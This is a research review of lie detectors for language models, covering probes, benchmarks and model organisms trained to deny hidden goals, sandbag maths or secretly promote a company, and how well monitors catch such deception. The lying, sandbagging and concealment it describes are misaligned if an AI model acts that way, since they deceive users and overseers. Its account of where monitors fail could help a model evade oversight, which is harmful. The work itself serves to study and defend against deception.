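An earlier detector already judged the model's own replies, without using activations. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) guessed that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently from one that has been honest. They counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt.

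After a suspected lie, the model answers 48 fixed yes-no questions unrelated to it. It answers each one separately, with the conversation reset to the point just after the suspected lie. The detector, a logistic regression, takes the answers as ones and zeros and estimates the probability that the model lied. Twenty-four of the questions are about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 are about facts, and 14 have no clear answer. Some are nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. Any one of the three groups was enough to build a strong detector.

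Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5, instructed to lie about factual questions. Without retraining, it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, on answers that flattered a user's mistaken opinion, and on lies models told while playing a salesperson. They did not fully understand why it generalized. Its performance varied. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an AUROC of 0.76 for lies told to reach a goal.

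Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the detector with 50 questions, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the bare answers. On lies they prompted from a range of models, its median balanced accuracy was 0.81. The detector did worse when they replaced the probabilities with activations recorded at the same answers, with a median of 0.76.

The method suits an outsider who can question a model but can't see its activations, and a lying model can't easily prepare for arbitrary questions. But the classifier learns how models tend to behave after lying, and doesn't identify which belief the lie contradicted.

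### The Apollo probe

In February 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*. Later studies often use their probe as a baseline. Its training pairs resemble those behind Zou and colleagues' honesty direction. Each pair consists of two chats in which the model's reply is the same factual statement, but the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start) tells the model to pretend to be "an honest person" in one and "a deceptive person" in the other. The researchers cut off the end of the statement and train a logistic regression on the activations at one layer to distinguish the two kinds of chat.

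Papers differ slightly on which tokens the probe uses. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* drops the last five tokens of the statement and uses the rest. Cooney and colleagues drop the last five words and train on the last five tokens of what remains.

The probe's score for a new reply is the average of its scores for each token. The researcher chooses a threshold that flags 1% of replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, on the assumption that these replies are honest.

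Apollo's test data was much less like simple factual statements than its training data. In one test the model conceals insider trading, in another it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging), and others involve role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that Apollo's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as the insider trading and sandbagging ones. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo's headline result was catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

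This was impressive for a probe trained on unfinished statements of fact, but it also made mistakes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that it sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and Parrack and colleagues found in a follow-up study that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play. The probes may partly detect whether a model is recalling facts or making things up, which it does in fiction as well as in deception.

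### From 96% to 73%

Cooney and colleagues replicated the probe but could match Apollo's figure only by following the released code, which appeared to differ from the method as described. The described method averages the token scores within each reply, then sets the threshold at the score that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of *tokens* exceeded.

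The right threshold depends on whether false alarms are counted by token or by reply. Suppose 97 of 100 ordinary replies are 200 tokens long and every token in them scores 0.1. The other three are single-token replies that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A threshold just above 0.1 flags only 3 of the 19,403 tokens, which is well under 1%. But it flags 3 of the 100 replies, triple the intended rate of 1%. To flag only one reply, the threshold has to lie between 0.6 and 0.7, and it would then miss a lie that scores 0.5, which the lower threshold would catch.

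With the threshold set by reply, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies on Apollo's role-playing dataset, down from 96%. Cooney and colleagues give the corrected figure only for that dataset, so the drop on the others could be larger or smaller. Apollo had warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies caught.

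The correction does not change how the probe ranks replies, but it shows how much a headline result about caught lies can depend on a single number that researchers choose from unrelated data. On a broader set of prompted lies from 31 models, Cooney and colleagues' version of the probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84, but it was close to chance on models they had trained to hide a belief.

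### A thousand false alarms

Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a company runs the corrected probe over 100,000 replies. The probe catches about 73 of the 100 lies and also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest replies, or 999. About 7% of the 1,072 flagged replies are lies.

| Share of lies caught | False positive rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
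| 96% | 1% | 96 | 999 | 8.8% |
| 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| 73.2% | 0.07% | 73 | 70 | 51% |

The original figure of 96% would have made little difference. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,400 for half the flags to be correct.

Such a probe could still help reviewers decide what to read first. A reviewer who reads 1,072 flagged replies would find 73 lies, compared with about one in the same number of random replies. But a single flag is too little evidence for a company to punish or retrain a model. The 1% false alarm rate also comes from everyday instructions, and the real rate could be much higher if users ask for a lot of fiction.

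### Seven kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test whether lie detectors work on more than one kind of lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). The benchmark defines a model's belief as what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. Its seven datasets vary the reason for lying and the subject of the lie.

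| Dataset | How the model lies |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The system prompt tells it to deceive, and it misjudges a factual statement that it otherwise judges correctly. |
| Convincing game | Its instructions are to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. |
| Insider trading | It conceals that it traded on inside information. |
| Harm-pressure choice | The user seems to want to cause harm, and it picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. |
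| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The user seems to want to cause harm, and it denies knowing an answer that it knows. |
| Gender-Secret | Fine-tuning has taught it the user's gender, and it denies knowing it. |
| Soft-Trigger | Fine-tuning makes it answer wrongly when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase. |

Probes trained, like Apollo's, on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of these datasets at the usual 1% threshold. The strongest detector overall was a language model that read the transcript and judged whether it contained a lie.

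Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven kinds of probe on four of the datasets. The probes read the activations of Mistral Small 3.1 at two points, 20% and 66% of the way through its layers. The table gives the AUROC at each point for three of the probes. The first is an ordinary linear probe. The second reads activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prefilled answer of "No". The third reads activations at the same place, but is trained on half of the dataset and tested on the other half.

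| Dataset | Linear probe | Follow-up question | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender-Secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations contain enough information to separate lies from honest replies, given labelled examples of that kind of lie, but not that the information is about lying. The first column shows that a direction learned from other data mostly misses this information. Reading deeper layers helped with the convincing game but made the linear probe worse than chance on harm-pressure choice.

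More elaborate probes did not solve the problem. A version of Bürger and colleagues' method, which separates truth from negation, averaged 0.48 across the table's datasets and depths, against 0.47 for the linear probe. A probe that can combine pairs of activations averaged 0.42.

The share of lies caught can also overstate how well a probe works. On harm-pressure choice, the linear probe at the shallower point caught 96% of lies at a threshold of 0.5. But its AUROC was only 0.64, which means it must also have flagged at least about a third of the honest replies.

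The low scores on harm-pressure choice may partly reflect bad labels. Its questions come from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of WMDP's questions may have a wrong or ambiguous answer key. When a second model checked the answer key for the questions Llama answered, it disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If an answer marked wrong is actually right, the model wasn't lying, and a detector that correctly classifies the reply as honest loses points.

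### When a lie and an honest reply are the same sentence

The benchmark's most striking failure was on the harm-pressure knowledge report dataset, where its own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B, far worse than guessing. Al Zami and colleagues point to the wording of the replies. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 deny knowing the answer, while honest replies more often claim to know it. A rule that called every denial a lie would have an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations, and the opposite rule, which treats denials as honest, would have an AUROC of 0.084. The probe's score is close to that of the opposite rule, so the probe may mostly have responded to the wording of denials.

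Llama replied "I do not know the answer." 78 times when it knew the answer and 112 times when it didn't. A judge can't tell these replies apart by their wording, and even a judge that reads the question has to guess what the model knows. These replies are therefore a good test of whether activations can reveal a lie that the transcript hides.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect directly whether a model knows the answer to a question. They used 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial into the model's reply after every question, then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. This gave them a direction for "knows the answer" without using any examples of a model lying.

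The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. However, the two sets of questions differed enough in subject and form that a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. With a second set of more closely matched questions, the classifier could tell them apart 86% of the time, and the new direction met all 11 criteria the researchers had set beforehand. This is modest evidence that a probe can detect something a reader can't. The probe works because the researchers knew what the lie would be about and built a direction for that one fact.

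Overall accuracy was still low. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, using thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### Anthropic's tests on dishonest Claude models

Wang and colleagues tested lie detection in the same five settings they used to test their honesty methods. Two use an ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, which lies when a user seems to intend harm or when its assigned role gives it a reason, as in the MASK benchmark. In the other three, fine-tuning produced the dishonesty. One model pursues a hidden goal and denies it. Another does worse at maths unless the prompt contains a password. The third obeys instructions written in a simple cipher and denies knowing what they say.

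The best methods did not use activations. Wang and colleagues quoted each transcript back to the model that had produced it and asked whether it contained falsehoods. This had an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty raised the average to 0.88, while steering the model towards honesty before asking reduced it to 0.54. Wang and colleagues stopped using truth probes after the probes did badly in the first two settings, MASK and the hidden goal. MASK was supposed to be the easy setting, and asking Claude scored about 0.95 there, so the lies were not especially hard to detect.

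Surprisingly, models fine-tuned to lie will identify their own lies. Wang and colleagues point out that the training taught the models to lie in certain situations, but not to defend those lies elsewhere. A model that lied consistently across situations could also lie about the transcript, and this method would then fail.

One detector that used Claude Haiku 3.5's internal activations made no errors in the harm-pressure setting. It relied on a sparse autoencoder feature for "correct multiple-choice answer". Like the direction for knowing an answer, this feature detects something much narrower than lying.

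Most of the prompted detectors flagged about 5% of Claude's replies to ordinary questions, which in everyday monitoring would mean about 5,000 flags per 100,000 replies. Some of these replies contained errors that the model could recognise, which Wang and colleagues count as lies, so the correct rate is unknown. The researchers thought most of the detectors might be useful for searching through old transcripts, but were not confident.

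### One probe for each kind of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026) examined which part of Apollo's recipe limits its performance. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of system prompts, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

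They then wrote 23 pairs of prompts based on a psychological classification of deception, covering types such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth, with 7 non-deceptive pairs as controls. Another 34 pairs varied the wording. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets from Apollo, Liars' Bench and MASK.

| Dataset | Apollo's prompts | Best-matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
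| MASK, false news and similar | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, chosen on a small set of held-out examples, averaged 0.721. So picking better prompts helps a little if one probe is used for every dataset, and a lot more if each dataset gets its own. For facts that a model knows but denies under pressure, the best prompts were about dishonesty under pressure, and for sandbagging, they were about concealment.

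The scores in the last column are too high because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. With so many candidates, some will do well by luck. The researchers acknowledge this, and report that in experiments on synthetic data, probes matched to a known type of deception in advance often beat Apollo's. Cooney and colleagues found no overall gain from training their probe on the more varied prompts. Its median balanced accuracy on their prompted lies was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for Apollo's prompts.

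Matching the probe to the lie also requires knowing which lie to expect. A bank worried about concealed trades can prepare a probe for them, but a developer worried that a model has some unknown goal doesn't know what form the deception would take.

Detectors with far more capacity than a linear probe have the same difficulty. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled replies in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect their own lies in transcripts. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

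How well training carried over depended on how similar the lies looked. Training on a task where models denied having an ability helped with chess positions where models deliberately played badly, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues also changed about a quarter of their labels on review, so some of the supposed lies may have been confusion or simple agreement with the user. Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked, with no extra training.

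### How much each level of access adds

Outside auditors rarely see a model's activations, because companies want to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much worse lie detectors perform without them. They trained small neural networks on the instructed-deception replies in Liars' Bench, starting with only the text of the question and reply. They then added a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to its words, then the activations nearest the output, and then those from earlier layers.

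The first layer of activations added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts could not fully replace the activations. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. The benefit varied by model, since text alone already gave 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral also kept gaining from deeper layers.

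This makes a fairly strong case for giving auditors access to one layer, as long as they know what kind of lie they are looking for. With full access and all the data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on instructed deception but 0.67 on three kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. On harm-pressure choice, they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. On that task, adding activations made the detectors worse than using word probabilities alone, and in most cases more training data also made transfer worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned traces of the instruction to lie, which the other lies don't share. The same objection was raised earlier to the honesty direction. If so, part of the 0.13 comes from detecting the instruction in the activations.

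A 2026 competition called Aletheia's Quest let teams compare both kinds of access on ten unseen datasets. The research group EleutherAI took part and tried hundreds of detectors on more than 30 datasets. Al Zami and colleagues report that, in the track that allowed access to activations, the winner on the unseen datasets scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Their own detector, which reads activations, would have come 16th of 30.

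## 2026: Lie detectors tested on models trained to hide a belief

Every score in these benchmarks depends on labels that mark replies as honest or as lies. To label a reply a lie, a researcher has to know that the model believes the opposite of what it said. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argued that the field lacks examples that meet this standard. They consider this shortage the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception.

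### Habits, bluffs and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They compare it with simpler kinds of deception in animals. A stick insect fools predators by its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has got it into the garden before. By contrast, a poker player's bluff is strategic because she bases it on what she expects her opponent to believe.

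A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably like the dog. The name may trigger the wrong answer without the model trying to make Alice believe anything, so a detector that doesn't flag this answer as a lie may be working correctly. An observer can test whether a dog is just following a habit by watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can similarly change what a model has reason to believe about its user and see whether its behaviour changes.

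Prompts cause a different problem because they can change a model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers suspect that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere. The convincing game in Liars' Bench has a similar set-up and counts such claims as lies.

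Whether Gemini is lying depends on how lying is defined. Cooney and colleagues point out that some earlier work, including Liars' Bench, treats a model as lying if it holds a belief contrary to its statement in any context. Gemini identifies itself as Gemini in ordinary conversations, so by this definition its claim to be Qwen is a lie. Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold the contrary belief at the moment it speaks, so by their definition Gemini isn't lying if the prompt changed its belief. Their definition suits a probe better, because a probe reads the activations from that moment. The earlier definition is easier to check, because a researcher can ask the same question in another conversation.

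The stricter definition makes testing circular. If researchers can show that a model believes the opposite of what it is saying, they have already detected the lie by some method. A test set can therefore include only lies that some method can catch, so a detector's score on it is weak evidence about lies that no method can catch. Training a chosen belief into a model doesn't avoid this, because researchers still have to check that the model acquired the belief.

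One partial solution is to use models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the answer contradicts the reasoning, researchers can fairly confidently label it a lie. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But a test set built this way contains only lies that the written reasoning reveals, so it can't show whether a detector would catch other lies.

### Thirteen models that reason about what they hide

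Cooney and colleagues began by examining seven existing families of model organisms with public weights. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family had been trained to do badly on tests, and its developers had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

Many of these organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. The ordinary version, with no hidden goal, answered 4 of 22 questions as if it had one. It also falsely confessed to four specific hidden behaviours 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. If a model doesn't know what it has learned to do, its denial may be an honest mistake.

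The researchers therefore trained new organisms on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which both reason in writing before they answer. They chose seven hidden behaviours:

| Organism | What it does but denies when asked |
|---|---|
| Animal welfare | Avoids or redirects requests that could increase animal suffering, such as recipes for foie gras |
| Contextual optimism | Gives only praise to users who seem to be Anthropic researchers |
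| Invented citations | Makes up references when it answers questions about AI safety |
| Self-promotion | Presents itself favourably in comparisons with other models |
| Gender secret (female) | Assumes the user is a woman and adapts its answers |
| Gender secret (male) | Assumes the user is a man and adapts its answers |
| Maths sandbagger | Gives wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages |

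One of the 14 combinations of model and behaviour did not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13.

To train each organism, they first wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. The base model answered about 2,000 questions with this prompt, and another model made small corrections. Then they removed the prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the corrected answers, including the reasoning. The trained model behaves much as if it could still see the prompt. When a user asks the female gender organism whether it believes the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

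The researchers checked for the hidden belief mainly by discarding any reply whose reasoning did not clearly show it. This check has a weakness, because they had trained the organisms on reasoning text. An organism might write "I know the user is female" out of habit, without using that information.

They therefore also gave the gender and maths organisms new tasks where the belief would affect the answer but nobody asked about it. In French, for example, "I went to the bakery" is "je suis allée" if the speaker is a woman and "je suis allé" if the speaker is a man. The gender organisms used the gender they had learned in 60% of these tasks on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for the male organism in Liars' Bench. Even a perfect organism might not reach 100%, because some tasks can be answered well without assuming a gender. When given new maths questions, including puzzles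 that disguised the maths in words, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time.

These results make it much less likely that the organisms had only memorised a denial. They show that the model uses the belief in other tasks, but the evidence that it holds the belief while denying it still comes from the reasoning text.

### The "Did you lie?" probe

Cooney and colleagues also built a new detector, the "Did you lie?" probe, which is trained on follow-up questions about a model's replies. Earlier researchers had asked models such questions and applied existing probes to the answers, but those probes had not been trained on follow-up questions.

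To make the training data, the researchers ask a model which country a famous city is in, using only cities it knows. A system prompt tells it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. They then ask, "Did you lie in the last message?" and save the activations at the word "yes" or "no". An honest model and a liar that stands by its lie both answer "no", so a probe has to use some other difference in the activations to tell them apart. Asking whether the answer was honest or truthful worked slightly less well, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.79 on prompted lies, compared with 0.82 for the original question.

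The researchers compared the new probe with the Apollo probe, the unrelated-questions detector and a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro. The judge reads the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied.

The first comparison used prompted lies about trivia from 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The prompts gave 64 reasons or instructions to lie, and half told the model to keep lying if challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This trend partly reflects whether the model wrote out reasoning for the judge to read, in the judge's case. Its balanced accuracy was 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and some older Gemma models, which answer without reasoning first, and 0.98 on several of the strongest models.

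Some of these prompts, especially those that ask for role-play, may make a model sincerely adopt the false belief, so Cooney and colleagues use this test mainly to compare detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* later tried the "Did you lie?" probe on personas with false beliefs.

### From prompted lies to trained lies

For the trained organisms, each test mixed questions about the hidden behaviour with similar questions the organism could answer honestly. The gender organisms, for example, had to say whether they knew the user's gender and whether they knew the user's age or hair colour. The researchers trained every detector except the judge separately for each organism. The table gives the medians.

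| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, although the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance. The Apollo probe still tends to score lies above honest replies, but its threshold comes from replies to everyday instructions and doesn't suit these organisms. The "Did you lie?" probe's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from a better threshold.

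The drop could come from the training or from the kind of lie, since denying a secret about the user is unlike giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. To separate the two, the researchers gave the system prompts for the gender secret to a Qwen 3.5 27B without that training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its poor result on the trained gender organisms seems to be due to training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions scored only 0.50 and 0.51 on the prompted model. They fail on this kind of lie even without the training, so their figures in the table overstate the effect of training.

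*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that had not been trained to hide a belief. Its lie detector had an overall AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. It separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but barely distinguished uninstructed lies from truthful replies. Luikham's probe transferred much better between instructed and uninstructed lies, though the prompt in that study always stated the relevant fact. A high score on instructed lies therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will do on other lies.

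The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, by far the best result, but the design of the test favours it. Suppose an organism tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals the belief in 80 of them. The researchers discard the other 20 because they can't confirm the belief. If the judge catches 72 of the remaining 80, its measured detection rate is 90%, but its true rate is 72% if it would have missed all 20 discarded lies. The researchers also didn't train the organisms to keep their secrets out of their reasoning, which a model trying to avoid detection might do.

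### A weak hope and a strong hope

How much these results matter depends on what people want from a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope, that detectors will be useful as one auditing tool among several, and a strong hope, that they will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

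For the weak hope, a detector can be useful even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. An auditor can use its flags to decide what to investigate with other tools. This approach also makes sense because a model may have a harmful goal without being aware of it. It could then deny the goal sincerely, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial.

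The argument for pursuing the strong hope is that the most dangerous models would probably be aware of their goals. A model may need to keep its goal in mind to carry out a plan over many conversations without getting caught. A single dangerous action could be a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, but evidence that the model also has a harmful goal would be a reason to expect further harm.

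Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods fall far short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible. They suggest training detectors on more varied examples and using activations from more than a single layer of the model.

### Training on 163,016 transcripts

Four months later, in *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI reported much better results on the same organisms, using more data and larger probes. Their training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources.

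The researchers train their probes on "contextual" falsehoods, which contradict either a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, such as a web search result. Anyone can verify these labels without investigating what a particular model believes, so the same transcripts can be used to train probes for any model. The researchers then test whether the probes also detect "introspective" falsehoods, which a reader can't identify from the transcript alone. For example, the same denial of a hidden goal may be true for one model and false for another.

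Most of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. A user might ask, "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is false after a deceptive answer, and "No" is false after an honest one. Because the dataset includes all four combinations, a probe has to compare the reply with the earlier answer and can't succeed just by detecting the word "Yes" or an earlier lie.

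Their most flexible detector, the axial probe, is a small transformer. It takes activations from six layers at every token of the last question and answer, then combines them across tokens and layers. On Qwen 3.6 27B it has about 7.6 million weights, compared with about 5,000 for a linear probe on one layer. A probe this large could learn patterns that a linear probe can't, but it could also learn more accidental features of its training data.

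### How much of the gap it closes

The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on lies from the seven types of organism that Cooney and colleagues created, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The table's figures for the single-layer linear probes, which Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained on FIBS, are ranges over the four deeper layers they tested.

| Probe | Citations, animals, praise and self-promotion | Gender | Maths | Median |
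|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Single-layer linear, trained on FIBS | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Axial, trained on FIBS | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The linear probes give a rough idea of where the improvement comes from. At the worst layer, FIBS training gave about the same median as the "Did you lie?" probe, so the larger probe accounts for the whole improvement. At the best layer, the linear probe reached 0.86, so about 0.09 of the improvement comes from the larger probe and about 0.11 from everything else. The researchers chose the best layer using the test results, so 0.11 is probably too high. They did not separate the effect of the training data from the other differences between the two studies.

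Several of those differences could matter. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on each organism's own answers about cities, while FIBS has far more varied transcripts, mostly written by other models. The older results are averaged over organisms built on two Qwen models, while the newer ones come only from organisms built on Qwen 3.6. For honest replies, the older test used the gender organisms' answers to questions about traits such as age, and the newer one used each organism's denials that it had another organism's goal.

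The two probes were also applied to different parts of the conversation. The "Did you lie?" probe was applied to the answer to its follow-up question. The axial probe's figure of 0.94 comes from applying it to the original denial, with the organism's reasoning still in context. That reasoning contains the hidden goal, so the probe may be detecting a contradiction between the reasoning and the reply. Such a contradiction resembles the contextual falsehoods in the probe's training data.

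Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.91 over eight organisms, one of which they had trained themselves. So most of the probe's ability to rank lies above honest denials doesn't depend on the reasoning being present. But on these organisms the probe did no better overall than a simple comparison of how likely the organism was to answer "No" or "Yes" to that question, which also had a median AUROC of 0.91.

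The eighth organism allowed a more controlled test. It secretly promotes Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power, but only when its system prompt describes the user as a business customer. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to business customers and in none of 159 answers to free-tier users. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers, which were false, and 2% of its denials to free-tier users, which were true. Both sets of denials concern the same goal, so the probe must be responding to more than their wording.

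The results were much weaker across all eight organisms. With the reasoning removed and the same kind of threshold, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies, and the comparison of "No" and "Yes" caught 39%. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the model denies it. If the probe doesn't flag the denial, the probability of a hidden goal is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.13.

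The auditor can be 87% confident that the goal is absent, short of the 95% in the strong hope. Reaching 95% from this starting point would require a probe that catches about 80% of lies. Asking more questions would help only if the probe didn't make the same mistake each time. A flag would be more informative, raising the probability of a hidden goal from 20% to 83%.

This is good support for the weak hope, and the probes also did well at monitoring AI agents. In one test, the agents' system prompt gave them a harmful side task to carry out in secret. The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 0.987 for spotting steps towards that task, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text. In this test and a similar one, with false alarms held to 1% of steps, a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor based on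 the model Kimi K3. But these agents were following instructions, so the results don't show how well the probes would work on an agent with a harmful goal of its own.

The researchers also tested the probes on answers to 90 politically sensitive questions from models developed in China. With a follow-up question, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The researchers kept only the clearest cases, leaving out 81% to 92% of each model's answers. Another model judged whether each answer was truthful, but there was no separate check of what the tested model believed. If a model believed the official account it was repeating, its answer would be false but not a lie.

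Neither study trained its models to evade a lie detector. Training against a detector may teach a model to evade it rather than to be honest, as the title of Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave's paper *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) suggests.

### The organism that the new probe missed

The axial probe did slightly worse than the "Did you lie?" probe on only one organism, the maths sandbagger. With the reasoning removed, its AUROC fell to 0.63, and it caught only 5% of lies at a 2% false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the wording of the reasoning may matter, since the maths sandbagger tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, while the gender organisms write that they know the user's gender.

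They also suggest that the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal when the conversation contains no maths. To test this, they had it answer a maths question before asking about its behaviour, and the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. A more powerful tool, which gives written answers to questions about activations, had also done worst on this organism without the maths question, which fits their explanation. But the probe's score may also have risen because the organism's wrong answer conflicts with its later denial, and the probe was trained on conflicts of that kind.

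By the looser definition, the organism is lying in both conversations, because it reasons about underperforming when it does maths. By the stricter one, whether it is lying depends on what it believes during the denial. The test included only denials whose reasoning admitted the behaviour. If that reasoning reflects what the organism believes, the probe missed nearly all of its lies. If the reasoning is only a habit left over from training, the organism wasn't lying and the labels are wrong. Neither team has an independent way to tell which is true.

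## 2026: Role-play and the question of whose belief a probe reads

The dispute over the maths sandbagger depends on what a model believes at the moment it speaks. Role-play makes that harder to determine, because a model can speak as a character whose beliefs differ from the ones it normally expresses. For example, a chatbot told to play a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, although it normally says the Earth is round.

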